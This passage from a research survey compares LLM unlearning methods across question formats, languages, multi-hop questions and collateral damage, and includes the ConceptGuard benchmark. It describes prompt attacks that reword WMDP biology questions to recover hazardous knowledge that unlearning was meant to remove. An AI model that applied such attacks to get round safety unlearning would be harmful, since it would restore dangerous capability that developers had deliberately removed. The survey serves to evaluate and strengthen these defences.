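ORT's four formats form two pairs. The first pair consists of 2,879 plain questions about the targets and a version of each that the model must answer letter by letter. The second consists of 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences and a multiple-choice version of each. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the letter-by-letter and multiple-choice versions. Because both formats in a pair test the same knowledge, a difference in forgetting between them should come from the format. RippleBench could not isolate the effect of format because its new questions tested different facts.

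Gradient ascent and NPO trained on prose about each person, while rejection tuning and DPO trained on questions with answers. ROCR redirected each person's name to Donald Trump. Ye and colleagues unlearned one person at a time and averaged the results over the first 100 people. The table shows the percentage drop in the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

| Model | Method | Plain question | Letter by letter | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice |
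|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 14.6 | 49.0 | 20.0 |
| | NPO | 46.8 | 17.3 | 53.4 | 19.6 |
| | Rejection tuning | 58.1 | 19.2 | 34.0 | 5.7 |
| | DPO | 48.9 | 11.6 | 27.3 | 4.5 |
| | ROCR | 71.5 | 28.7 | 59.6 | 24.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 54.8 | 41.2 | 3.0 |
| | NPO | 53.1 | 79.5 | 55.2 | 3.5 |
| | Rejection tuning | 33.1 | −3.2 | 24.5 | 11.4 |
| | DPO | 36.2 | 51.4 | 38.1 | 10.8 |
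| | ROCR | 59.0 | 22.2 | 44.9 | 18.7 |

Rejection tuning shows the effect of training on one format most clearly. On Llama, it lowers the score by 58% on plain questions, which resemble its training data, by 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences, and by under 6% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO are each about as effective on fill-in-the-blank sentences as on plain questions, probably because they train on prose, which does not link the forgetting to a question format. They also lose most of their effect on multiple choice.

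ROCR lowers scores the most in every format on Llama. On Mistral, NPO lowers the fill-in-the-blank score more than ROCR does, but ROCR lowers the multiple-choice score much more.

### Separating transfer from total forgetting

A method that causes more forgetting in every format is useful, but it may not have a smaller gap between formats. Dividing the multiple-choice reduction by the fill-in-the-blank reduction gives a rough measure of how much forgetting carries over, regardless of how much the model forgets overall. The same calculation works for the other pair.

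| Method | Llama: multiple choice ÷ fill-in | Mistral: multiple choice ÷ fill-in | Llama: letters ÷ plain | Mistral: letters ÷ plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 1.29 |
| NPO | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Rejection tuning | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| DPO | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| ROCR | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

On Llama, ROCR's forgetting carries over to multiple choice no better than gradient ascent's. Ye and colleagues present ROCR as a step towards unlearning that does not depend on form, but on this model its advantage is only that it makes the model forget more.

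On Mistral, however, greater total forgetting cannot explain why ROCR lowers the multiple-choice score more than gradient ascent and NPO do. Gradient ascent and ROCR lower the fill-in-the-blank score by similar amounts, 41% and 45%, but gradient ascent lowers the multiple-choice score by 3% and ROCR by 19%. NPO lowers the fill-in-the-blank score more than ROCR does, but lowers the multiple-choice score by less than 4%.

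Rejection tuning has an even higher ratio than ROCR on Mistral, but its multiple-choice score fell just as far on questions about people the model was not meant to forget. It seems to have made the model worse at multiple choice in general. The ratios above 1 for letter-by-letter answers have a similar explanation, since gradient ascent, NPO and DPO also badly damaged letter-by-letter answers about other people.

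### Guessing, and the ease of recognition

Even complete forgetting would not give a ratio of 1 for multiple choice. If the questions have four options, a model with no relevant knowledge still gives the right letter a probability of about 25%. Llama starts at 71.5%, so its score can fall by at most 65% in relative terms, and Mistral's by at most 63%.

Measuring the reduction against only the part of the score above 25% corrects for this. The correction multiplies all of Llama's ratios by 1.54 and all of Mistral's by 1.58, so it doesn't change the order of the methods on either model. On Llama, gradient ascent and ROCR both rise to 0.63. On Mistral, ROCR rises to 0.66, but gradient ascent rises only to 0.12 and NPO to 0.10.

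A second difficulty remains after this correction. People often recognise a name that they could not have recalled, and a model can do the same. Suppose that it gives the right birth year a weight of $w$ and every other plausible year a weight of 1. If a fill-in-the-blank sentence leaves 100 other years open and a multiple-choice question leaves three, the probabilities of the right answer are

$$p_{\text{fill}}=\frac{w}{w+100},\qquad p_{\text{choice}}=\frac{w}{w+3}.$$

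Unlearning then lowers $w$ from its original value of 400, which weakens the fact itself by the same factor in both formats.

| $w$ | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Ratio of the reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.99 | – |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The low ratios for gradient ascent and NPO on Mistral therefore have two possible causes. Training may have suppressed the answer strings and left the facts intact, as Ye and colleagues suppose, or it may have slightly weakened every fact. A method that erased 40% of the facts and left the others intact would have a ratio of about 0.65, even with the same fall on fill-in-the-blank sentences. So the ratio partly measures whether forgetting is complete for some facts or partial for all of them. The cause hardly matters to a user who wants the information, because they can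 easily list some options.

ROCR's results give reason to doubt that string suppression explains the whole gap. ROCR never trains on an answer, so it has no particular strings to suppress, yet on Llama its ratios are close to those of gradient ascent and NPO in both pairs. Something about the formats must therefore lower the ratio for any method.

Letter-by-letter answers should be a cleaner test, since they offer no options to recognise. A consistent model should give an answer the same probability whether it is whole or spelled out, making the ratio 1. On Llama, the ratio is 0.40 or less for all five methods. But the size of this gap depends on how the score treats long answers. Ye and colleagues describe the score as the joint probability of the answer's tokens, but they follow TOFU, which adjusts for length. With that adjustment, halving an answer's probability would lower the score by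 50% if the answer is one token, but by only 11% if it is six letters.

### Open questions and multiple choice in the EMBER tests

Suslik and colleagues measured accuracy instead of probability. They wrote each test question in two versions with the same answer, one open and one with four options, and used 50 such pairs for each of 18 concepts. Since guessing scores 25% on multiple choice and practically nothing on open questions, they also define the share of the original accuracy that remains:

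$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}}-0.25}{\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}-0.25}\ \text{ for multiple choice},\qquad \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}\ \text{ for open questions}.$$

The last two columns apply these formulas to the average accuracies. SNMF factorizes MLP activations, and EMBER here edits only the token embeddings.

| Model | Method | Multiple choice (%) | Open (%) | Share left, multiple choice (%) | Share left, open (%) |
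|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 73.3 | 52.3 | 100 | 100 |
| | CRISP | 32.9 | 2.1 | 16 | 4 |
| | RMU | 43.4 | 7.3 | 38 | 14 |
| | SNMF | 43.7 | 12.9 | 39 | 25 |
| | EMBER | 49.4 | 25.3 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 84.4 | 67.1 | 100 | 100 |
| | CRISP | 36.9 | 4.8 | 20 | 7 |
| | RMU | 22.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 6 |
| | SNMF | 43.8 | 10.7 | 32 | 16 |
| | EMBER | 45.8 | 35.8 | 35 | 53 |

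Most of CRISP's 32.9% multiple-choice score on Gemma is what guessing would achieve. Without the correction, the model seems to have forgotten nearly everything on open questions but kept substantial knowledge on multiple choice. RMU leaves a more serious gap on Gemma, where the model can answer hardly any open questions but keeps over a third of its ability to pick the right option. On Llama, RMU brings scores in both formats close to the floor.

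EMBER has almost no gap between multiple-choice and open questions on Gemma. On Llama the gap is reversed, with more knowledge left on open questions. This may be because EMBER changes how the model reads certain tokens but doesn't change the output embeddings. The model has to read four possible answers in a multiple-choice question, but only has to produce an answer to an open one.

Adding EMBER to RMU on Gemma lowers multiple-choice accuracy from 43.4% to 29.9% but raises accuracy on open questions from 7.3% to 12.0%. Adding it to CRISP produces the same pattern on both models. This is probably because Suslik and colleagues chose each method's settings for the best balance of forgetting and preserved knowledge. Once EMBER does some of the erasing, a gentler version of the other method can give the best balance.

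They chose the settings using multiple-choice validation questions, which should favour low scores in that format. In a further experiment with eight of the concepts, they used open questions instead. The table shows the effect on multiple-choice accuracy.

| Method | Gemma: settings chosen on multiple choice | Gemma: settings chosen on open questions | Llama: settings chosen on multiple choice | Llama: settings chosen on open questions |
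|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2 | 74.2 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| CRISP | 28.7 | 58.5 | 38.3 | 61.0 |
| SNMF | 45.2 | 57.2 | 38.2 | 65.3 |
| PISCES | 60.5 | 66.8 | 51.5 | 76.0 |
| RMU | 43.2 | 41.5 | 25.2 | 24.2 |

When settings are chosen by accuracy on open questions, CRISP goes from nearly perfect forgetting on Gemma to keeping about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing on multiple choice, even though its accuracy on open questions is only 7.2%. Settings chosen on multiple choice, by contrast, also give low scores on open questions. This is consistent with the idea that a model can still recognize answers it can no longer recall, so developers should choose settings on multiple choice, where forgetting is harder to achieve.

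Only RMU is unaffected by the choice of format, probably because it leaves the later layers little usable information in any format. On Gemma, however, multiple-choice accuracy stays above 40%.

### PISCES and the output side of a concept

PISCES mainly suppresses answers to open questions, so Suslik and colleagues leave it out of their main table and report its results on the same eight concepts separately. With settings chosen on multiple-choice questions, PISCES lowers Gemma's accuracy from 62.0% to 6.5% on open questions, but only from 74.2% to 60.5% on multiple choice. It lowers Llama's accuracy from 74.5% to 5.3% on open questions and from 86.2% to 51.5% on multiple choice.

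With PISCES, Gemma keeps 72% of its knowledge on multiple-choice questions and 10% on open-ended ones, corrected for chance. This is the widest gap of any method in these experiments. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on free-form answers, so its slight lead over ELM and RMU in their results comes entirely from the format in which it erases more.

The gap probably arises because PISCES acts on the tokens that a concept promotes. After an edit for Harry Potter, the model is less likely to write "Hogwarts", but the edit does not directly lower the probability of the letter "A" when option A is Hogwarts. A weight edit that targets a concept can therefore have the same weakness as a loss on strings of text.

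Combining PISCES with EMBER lowers multiple-choice accuracy to 37.0% in Gemma and 33.5% in Llama, while accuracy on open-ended questions stays below 9%. Much of the knowledge that remains after PISCES therefore depends on how the model processes the concept's tokens.

### Reworded questions about hazardous biology

Neither ORT nor the EMBER tests include ELM. The best evidence on whether its forgetting carries over to new wording comes from *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), which tested unlearned models on several altered forms of the WMDP biology questions. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scores 66.5% on the original questions. After unlearning with either ELM or RMU, it averages about 30% across the altered forms, compared with 25% for guessing.

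The two models reach that score in different ways. ELM's model replies with a valid option letter 90% of the time, and about 30% of those answers are right. RMU's model does so only 40% of the time, and about 40% of those answers are right. Jang and colleagues credit replies without a valid letter with 25%, the score for guessing, which pulls RMU's average down. When they instead took whichever of the four letters had the highest score inside the model, the results were similar for most methods, so the badly formatted replies probably don't conceal much knowledge.

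Averaging also obscures one large failure, in which a single type of alteration raised ELM's accuracy to 57.3%, restoring more than three quarters of the original model's advantage over guessing. No other method recovered as much, but ELM models based on Mistral and Llama 3 also recovered some accuracy. ELM learns its new predictions on a particular set of passages, and an unusual prompt may differ enough from them for the old predictions to return.

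Jang and colleagues also tested gradient difference, a text-based objective. The gradient-difference model's accuracy on the biology questions stayed low under all the alterations, unlike the ELM model's. But that model had also lost more general knowledge, as measured by a short version of MMLU. Jang and colleagues suggest that its accuracy may have stayed low partly because the model had become worse overall.

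Few studies seem to directly compare text-based objectives with methods such as ELM, PISCES or CRISP on the same altered questions. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* is another that does, testing ELM, RMU and NPO on WMDP's biology questions. On the unaltered questions, all three methods reduce the accuracy of Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B to between 25% and 33%. Under the most effective of several attacks, accuracy rises to between 49% and 54% for ELM and NPO, but stays below 37% for RMU.

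In these results, ELM's forgetting did not clearly extend further than NPO's. Its worst-case score is five points lower than NPO's on Llama and two points higher on Zephyr. ELM kept more general knowledge, with an MMLU score five points above NPO's on Llama and over ten points above it on Zephyr. A stronger ELM edit that sacrificed this extra knowledge might have resisted the attacks better, but the experiment did not compare the methods at equal levels of collateral damage. RMU's advantage is convincing on Zephyr, where it also preserved the most general knowledge of the three methods, but less so on Llama, where it preserved the least.

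### Other languages

Translating a question changes almost all of its tokens but none of the facts, so it is a demanding test of unlearning methods whose loss is computed on particular strings. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and added Latin-alphabet versions of the Hindi and Chinese. They unlearned the fictional authors in one language and asked about them in the others. Their methods included gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and their own earlier method, UNLEARN. UNLEARN finds the directions in the weights that the model uses for the forget set, separates them from those the model also needs for other tasks, and removes them.

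Only UNLEARN reached the threshold for successful forgetting in a language it had not trained on. Most of the other methods also failed when both the training and the questions were in English, so their failures in other languages are weak evidence about whether forgetting carries over. NPO provides better evidence because it achieved strong forgetting in English, though it made the model much less useful, and still failed in other languages.

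Forgetting spread better from English to other languages than the reverse, and it spread less well to Hindi and Chinese in their own scripts. Writing Hindi in the Latin alphabet improved the transfer from English. The words are the same in either script, so some of the barrier must come from the tokens.

Lizzo and Heck also unlearned the authors in every language except one, then tested the model on the omitted language. Forgetting improved for each omitted language. Training on many formats and testing on another could similarly show whether the format gap is a difference of degree. However, the study focuses on UNLEARN after its first experiments, so it does not establish that NPO would benefit as much from a more varied forget set.

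Other work broadly agrees. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also finds that transfer is uneven and weakens across scripts, but it uses TOFU and three of the same models, so it adds little independent evidence. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) finds that forgetting stays mostly within the training language, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French. According to *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), transfer depends on whether two languages share a script and a family, and on how much of each was in the pretraining data.

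Newly learned facts also carry over poorly to some languages. In that last study, a Gemma 2 9B model that had learned new facts in English scored 97 when asked about them in English, 86 in German, 47 in Russian and 12 in Chinese. If a model could barely recall a fact in Chinese before unlearning, a low Chinese score afterwards is weak evidence that unlearning removed it.

Low scores can also come from damage to the model's ability in a whole language. In one experiment in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a model trained with NPO on Arabic texts scored 0.596 in Arabic on knowledge it was supposed to keep, but averaged only 0.030 in the other languages. Such a model would fail nearly all English questions, including those about the target.

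Lizzo and Heck did not test ELM, PISCES or CRISP, and neither did *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 invented actors in five languages. FAME also cannot measure whether forgetting transfers between languages, because each actor appears in only one language.

### Questions that combine facts

A user can also ask about a fact indirectly. If a model has been trained to forget that a certain Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the user can ask which continent his country is on. To answer, the model has to recall the country but not name it, so training that lowers the probability of "France" does not directly block the answer.

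Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared direct questions with six kinds of question that require an extra step of reasoning. The table shows two of these: chain questions, which link two facts, as in the example, and elimination questions, which rule out candidates so that only one is left. The figures are the percentage by which accuracy fell after unlearning.

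| Model | Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 |
| | NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 |
| | RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | Gradient ascent | 29.3 | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| | NPO | 28.4 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| | RMU | 17.7 | 21.5 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Gradient ascent | 17.6 | 34.1 | 17.6 |
| | NPO | 58.9 | 65.9 | 15.9 |
| | RMU | 50.7 | 49.4 | 29.5 |

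Forgetting carries over surprisingly well to chain questions, even with gradient ascent and NPO. If these methods only suppressed the string "France", the model should still be able to answer "Europe" when "France" is just an intermediate step. Damage to reasoning could explain part of the effect, but the results still suggest that text-based objectives sometimes affect more than the strings they train on.

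Elimination questions are much more resistant to unlearning. NPO's effect on them is less than half its effect on direct questions in all three models. These questions narrow the possible answers, as multiple choice does, so a model with a weakened memory of the fact may still find the right one.

In every model, RMU keeps a larger share of its effect on elimination questions than NPO does, although it causes less forgetting on direct questions. This fits the theory that objectives acting on internal vectors depend less on format. But the evidence is noisy. RMU's effect on elimination questions in Llama is almost four times its effect on direct ones, which no simple account of transfer predicts. Another method in the study, which shifts the model's attention, raised Llama's accuracy on one kind of reasoning question by 55%, so the scores must depend on more than whether the model still knows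 the fact. Qian and colleagues did not include ELM, PISCES or CRISP, so the methods that define their target most explicitly as a concept remain untested on multi-hop questions.

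## Damage to related and general knowledge

Most unlearning studies check for collateral damage with MMLU, which averages accuracy over 57 subjects. If all subjects count equally, a drop from 70% to chance in one subject lowers the average by only 0.8 points. RMU had a similar effect on Zephyr-7B, whose accuracy on introductory virology fell to chance while its overall MMLU score dropped by one point. Small samples make such a loss even harder to see. Suslik and colleagues, for example, test with 1,000 MMLU questions, or about 18 per subject.

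MMLU is also a multiple-choice test, so it misses damage that appears only when a model has to write its own answer. Ye and colleagues found that rejection tuning and DPO hardly changed scores on MMLU or on TruthfulQA, another multiple-choice test, but scores on TriviaQA, where the model answers in its own words, fell considerably. The models had started to refuse some questions unrelated to the person they were meant to forget.

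Questions about topics close to the target are a harder test. A model probably uses many of the same weights for *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*, and far fewer of those weights for algebra. An edit that is slightly too broad will therefore damage the model's knowledge of other fantasy novels before it damages its knowledge of algebra.

### Similar subjects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured similar-domain accuracy with free-form questions. After erasing Harry Potter, for instance, they asked about *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel. The table shows accuracy after erasure as a percentage of the original accuracy, averaged over their eleven concepts.

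| Method | Gemma 2 2B: similar domain | Gemma 2 2B: MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B: similar domain | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 84.1 | 97.2 | 87.6 | 99.4 |
| RMU | 77.2 | 92.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| ELM | 53.9 | 89.3 | 71.1 | 98.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 40.1 | 57.0 | 77.2 | 80.7 |
| MEMIT | 38.0 | 56.9 | 58.7 | 92.8 |

ELM barely lowered Llama's MMLU score, but it reduced the model's accuracy on similar subjects by more than a quarter. Even PISCES, the most precise method here, reduced accuracy on similar subjects by 12% to 16%. The margins of error for this accuracy are about five points, so PISCES is clearly better than ELM on both models, probably better than RMU on Gemma, and no better than RMU on Llama.

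The MMLU percentages also understate the damage done by the most harmful methods, because guessing already scores 25%. If Gemma started at 54.2%, as it did in the EMBER experiments, then MEMIT's 56.9% means a final score of about 31%, and the model would have lost four fifths of its advantage over guessing.

Suslik and colleagues asked about similar subjects in two formats, multiple choice and open questions. The figures below are plain accuracies in per cent.

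| Method | Gemma: multiple choice | Gemma: open | Gemma: MMLU | Llama: multiple choice | Llama: open | Llama: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.2 | 81.9 | 54.2 | 92.4 | 79.3 | 65.0 |
| EMBER | 86.4 | 77.1 | 53.7 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| SNMF | 69.9 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 75.1 | 53.2 | 58.7 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 77.8 | 59.6 | 51.0 | 76.4 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| CRISP | 70.9 | 41.9 | 52.6 | 76.6 | 43.4 | 59.3 |
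| CRISP with EMBER | 82.0 | 69.1 | 53.2 | 79.2 | 56.0 | 60.4 |
| RMU | 72.4 | 46.0 | 50.3 | 78.0 | 44.9 | 62.2 |
| RMU with EMBER | 80.8 | 63.8 | 51.8 | 81.6 | 56.4 | 62.0 |

CRISP lowers Gemma's MMLU score by less than two points, but Gemma's accuracy on open questions about similar subjects falls from 81.9% to 41.9%. Under RMU it falls to 46.0%. The damage appears smaller on multiple-choice questions about similar subjects, where Gemma retains 71% of its accuracy after CRISP, corrected for guessing, compared with 51% on open questions. So the format gap affects collateral damage as well as forgetting. The tuning may have widened the gap, because Suslik and colleagues chose every method's settings on multiple-choice questions, which would not have penalized a setting for ruining open answers about similar subjects.

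Adding EMBER recovers much of the lost accuracy. With CRISP on Gemma, accuracy on open questions about similar domains rises from 41.9% to 69.1%. Some of this gain comes from weaker erasure, since accuracy on open questions about the target also rises, from 2.1% to 10.1%. But with SNMF, EMBER improves both erasure and similar-domain accuracy on both models. On multiple-choice questions, it reduces the damage from every method without weakening erasure.

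Gandikota and colleagues report that ELM and RMU both slightly lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to biosecurity and cybersecurity, and that ELM lowered it less. RMU's drop on virology, however, was more than slight. On MMLU as a whole, ELM lost about a point more than RMU, so choosing between them by overall score would favor RMU, even though it did more harm to related knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues list damage to adjacent concepts among ELM's limitations, and they expect it to be worst where concepts are deeply interconnected.

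The low-rank adapter seems to limit ELM's damage. Training the same layers of Zephyr-7B without it lowered accuracy on WMDP biology to 25.4%, compared with 29.7% with the adapter, but also lowered MMLU to 45.2%, compared with 56.6%. ELM still lowered MMLU by about 2.5 points in the larger models Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B.

### People the model should remember

In ORT, Ye and colleagues use the same four formats to test what a model should keep and what it should forget. ORT's retain set has 5,533 plain questions and 5,846 fill-in-the-blank sentences. The total, 11,379, equals the number of RWKU's probes for neighbouring knowledge, so the questions presumably concern people and things close to the target. The table shows how far the probability of the right answer fell, in per cent, with negative numbers meaning that it rose.

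| Model | Method | Plain question | Letter by letter | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Gradient ascent | 8.4 | 4.2 | 21.0 | 8.4 |
| | NPO | 6.4 | 5.3 | 21.3 | 6.9 |
| | Rejection tuning | 48.1 | 13.9 | 29.1 | 5.3 |
| | DPO | 33.0 | 6.1 | 20.4 | 1.2 |
| | ROCR | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Gradient ascent | 16.1 | 41.5 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
| | NPO | 27.4 | 71.6 | 31.6 | 0.8 |
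| | Rejection tuning | 13.5 | −7.4 | 35.4 | 12.2 |
| | DPO | 15.8 | 45.4 | 29.1 | 11.0 |
| | ROCR | 7.2 | −3.3 | 6.4 | 1.9 |

ROCR never loses more than 7.8% in any format. Every other method loses more than 20% in at least one format on each model. The largest loss is NPO's 71.6% on Mistral's letter-by-letter answers. This is close to the 79.5% that NPO removed from answers about the target itself, so in that format NPO hardly distinguished between the people to forget and the people to keep.

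The damage tends to appear in the formats where a method causes the most forgetting. Rejection tuning trains on plain questions, and on Llama its losses on neighbouring people are largest on plain questions, at 48.1%, and smallest on multiple choice, at 5.3%. Testing the retain set only with multiple choice would have made all five methods look fairly safe on Llama.

The comparison favours ROCR because it uses its Wikipedia sample to protect other inputs, whereas Ye and colleagues describe gradient ascent and NPO as training only on texts about the target, without a retain term. Some of ROCR's advantage may come from this protection, and a retain term would give the text-based methods something similar. The experiment also removed knowledge of only one person at a time, so it does not show how the damage adds up over many deletion requests.

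### Comparing at equal forgetting

Nearly every unlearning method has a strength setting, such as the number of training steps in gradient ascent, $\eta$ in ELM or $\mu$ in PISCES. Increasing it usually causes more forgetting and more damage to other knowledge. An unedited model keeps all its knowledge, so a high score on preserved knowledge means little unless the model has also forgotten the target.

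A high score on similar-domain accuracy can be misleading, because a method may get it by erasing little of the target. In tests on Llama by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, AlphaEdit kept 77.2% of similar-domain accuracy and ELM kept only 71.1%, but AlphaEdit also left 73.6% of the accuracy on the target, while ELM left 21.2%.

Some pairs of results in the same study have nearly equal forgetting. On Gemma, ELM left 15.0% of the accuracy on the target and PISCES left 14.3%, but ELM removed 46.1% of similar-domain accuracy and PISCES removed 15.9%. ELM therefore did almost three times as much damage for nearly the same forgetting. On Llama, RMU left 8.3% of target accuracy and PISCES left 7.7%, while they removed 13.3% and 12.4% of similar-domain accuracy, a difference too small to matter. Feature editing thus has a large advantage over ELM on Gemma but no visible advantage over RMU on Llama.

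ORT allows a similar comparison with a text-based objective. On fill-in-the-blank sentences, gradient ascent lowered Mistral's score on the target by 41.2%, and ROCR lowered it by 44.9%. Scores on neighbouring people fell by 16.0% with gradient ascent and 6.4% with ROCR. ROCR therefore erased slightly more and did less than half the damage, though adding a retain term to gradient ascent might have narrowed the gap.

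Such matches are mostly luck, because researchers usually publish one setting per method and choose it by a combined score. Suslik and colleagues use the harmonic mean

$$H=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{E}+\frac{1}{S}+\frac{1}{C}},$$

where $E$ measures forgetting, $S$ preserved knowledge and $C$ coherence, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that a method leaves the text coherent ($C=1$) and can reach either $E=0.9$ with $S=0.5$, or $E=S=0.7$. The values of $H$ are 0.73 and 0.78, so the rule selects the milder edit. A more precise method might be able to keep $S$ at 0.7 with $E=0.9$, and the rule would then select that. The published results would show the two methods at different levels of forgetting, and a reader could not tell how they compare at the same level.

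Even when a method removes a similar share of the target knowledge, the measured damage can differ between experiments. The PISCES and EMBER experiments both tested RMU on the same Llama model with open questions. After RMU, the model kept 8.3% of its original accuracy on the target and 86.7% on similar subjects in the PISCES experiments, but about 6% and 57% in the EMBER experiments. The two experiments used different concepts and forget texts, and they tuned RMU on different question formats. These choices changed the damage by about 30 points, as much as the gap between ELM and PISCES on Gemma, so only comparisons within one experiment reveal much about the methods.

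### Damage to single words

An average over subjects can also hide a few words that the model no longer handles. EMBER changes the embeddings of particular tokens, so Suslik and colleagues tested each one with a prompt, written by a language model, that used the token in a context unrelated to the erased concept. A second language model compared the answers from before and after erasure and labelled each new answer as consistent with the old one, coherent but different in meaning, or incoherent.

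Each token also received a TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in texts about the concept and rare elsewhere. Incoherent answers clustered on tokens with high scores. After Valentine's Day was erased from Llama with EMBER and SNMF combined, the model's answers ranged from normal to incoherent. It described the scent of a rose normally. When asked to define romance, it wrote about a style of music, and when asked for a romantic film to watch that evening, it fell into a repetitive loop. After Harry Potter was erased from Gemma, the model still answered correctly about Prince Harry but asked for context when asked about Harry Potter.

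EMBER edits at most 0.034% of Gemma's vocabulary and 0.136% of Llama's, so such failures are rare in ordinary text. But some of the affected words are common, such as "romantic", which has many uses outside Valentine's Day. EMBER doesn't edit any token that occurs in its 300 general sentences, but a sample that small can easily miss a common word. A larger set of general sentences would probably protect such words with little downside.

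Suslik and colleagues found the same clustering after CRISP, RMU and SNMF, none of which edits embeddings, so embedding edits can't be the only cause of the incoherence. It seems to be a more general effect of erasing a concept, because a word that belongs almost entirely to that concept has little meaning left afterwards.

### Pairs of harmful and harmless questions

All these tests assume that unlearning should remove everything inside the concept and nothing else. *ConceptGuard*, published in August 2026, rejects that assumption for concepts with both harmful and harmless uses. For example, a model should refuse to write a script that steals user data but still explain how to protect that data.

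The benchmark has 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts. The harmful texts are GPT-3.5's answers to dangerous requests, taken from an existing dataset. GPT-5 labelled each request with a general concept, and two annotators merged narrow labels into broader ones and discarded doubtful cases. For each harmful text, GPT-5 then wrote a harmless question and answer on the same concept, of similar length and structure. The harmful texts form the forget set, and the harmless ones form the retain set. Cybersecurity is the largest concept, with 302 pairs, followed by social engineering with 219 and disinformation with 103.

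GPT-5.4 judges the models' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\text{Harm}_c$ be the average harmfulness of a model's answers to harmful questions about concept $c$, and $\text{Help}_c$ the average helpfulness of its answers to harmless ones. The contextual separation for the concept is

$$\text{Sep}(c)=\text{Help}_c-\text{Harm}_c .$$

The overall separation is the average over all concepts, weighted by the number of questions for each. A model that helps with every harmless request and no harmful one scores 1. A model that has lost the concept completely, or that helps equally with harmless and harmful requests, scores about 0.

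The researchers fine-tuned four models (Qwen 2.5 in three sizes, and Llama 3.1) on both sets, then tried to remove the harmful half with four methods. The methods were gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set; RMU; SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no frozen reference model; and UNDIAL, which trains a model to reproduce its own predictions with lower scores for the tokens in the forget texts. For two of the models, they also trained two references from the original weights, one on only the harmless texts and the other on the harmless texts together with refusals of all the harmful requests.

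| Version of the model | Qwen, 3B | Qwen, 7B | Qwen, 32B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both sets | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| UNDIAL | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| SimNPO | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Reference: harmless texts only | 0.56 | – | – | 0.62 |
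| Reference: harmless texts and refusals | 0.34 | – | – | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent made the 3B Qwen model nearly harmless, with a harm score of 0.07, but its help score was only 0.08. The judge is told to give incomprehensible answers a low harm score, so a broken model looks safe unless its help score is checked too. RMU and SimNPO did better, but on Llama RMU reached only half the separation of the reference that had never seen the harmful texts. RMU's harm score there was 0.21, well above the original model's 0.08, so unlearning had not fully undone the harmful fine-tuning.

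*ConceptGuard* concludes that separation depends more on the concept and the model than on the method, and the concept rankings support this. In the 3B Qwen model, anonymity and social media were among the three best-separated concepts for all four methods, while robotics and surveillance were among the three worst. In Llama, the best three for every method were encryption, social engineering and telecommunications. Automation was among the worst three in Llama for every method, but among the best three in Qwen for three of the methods.

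The overall scores, however, vary widely by method. For the 32B Qwen model they range from 0.01 to 0.53, whereas no single method's score varies by more than 0.27 between models. Gradient ascent accounts for much of that range, but a developer would still gain a lot by choosing RMU instead. The choice of method affects how well a model separates harmful from harmless uses on average, but has much less effect on which concepts it separates well.

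The experiment provides limited evidence about concept-level erasure for several reasons. None of the four methods tested is ELM, PISCES or CRISP. The researchers used shared settings without tuning them for each model. The harmful knowledge came from fine-tuning on short texts, as in TOFU, and the test questions were written to elicit those texts. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a method might separate the two by style.

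### When part of a concept is worth keeping

Despite these limits, the benchmark supports a serious objection to erasing whole concepts. If PISCES worked perfectly on cybersecurity, the model could neither attack a network nor help defend one, and its separation would be about zero. Similar-domain accuracy would not reveal the loss of defensive knowledge, because it covers only subjects outside cybersecurity.

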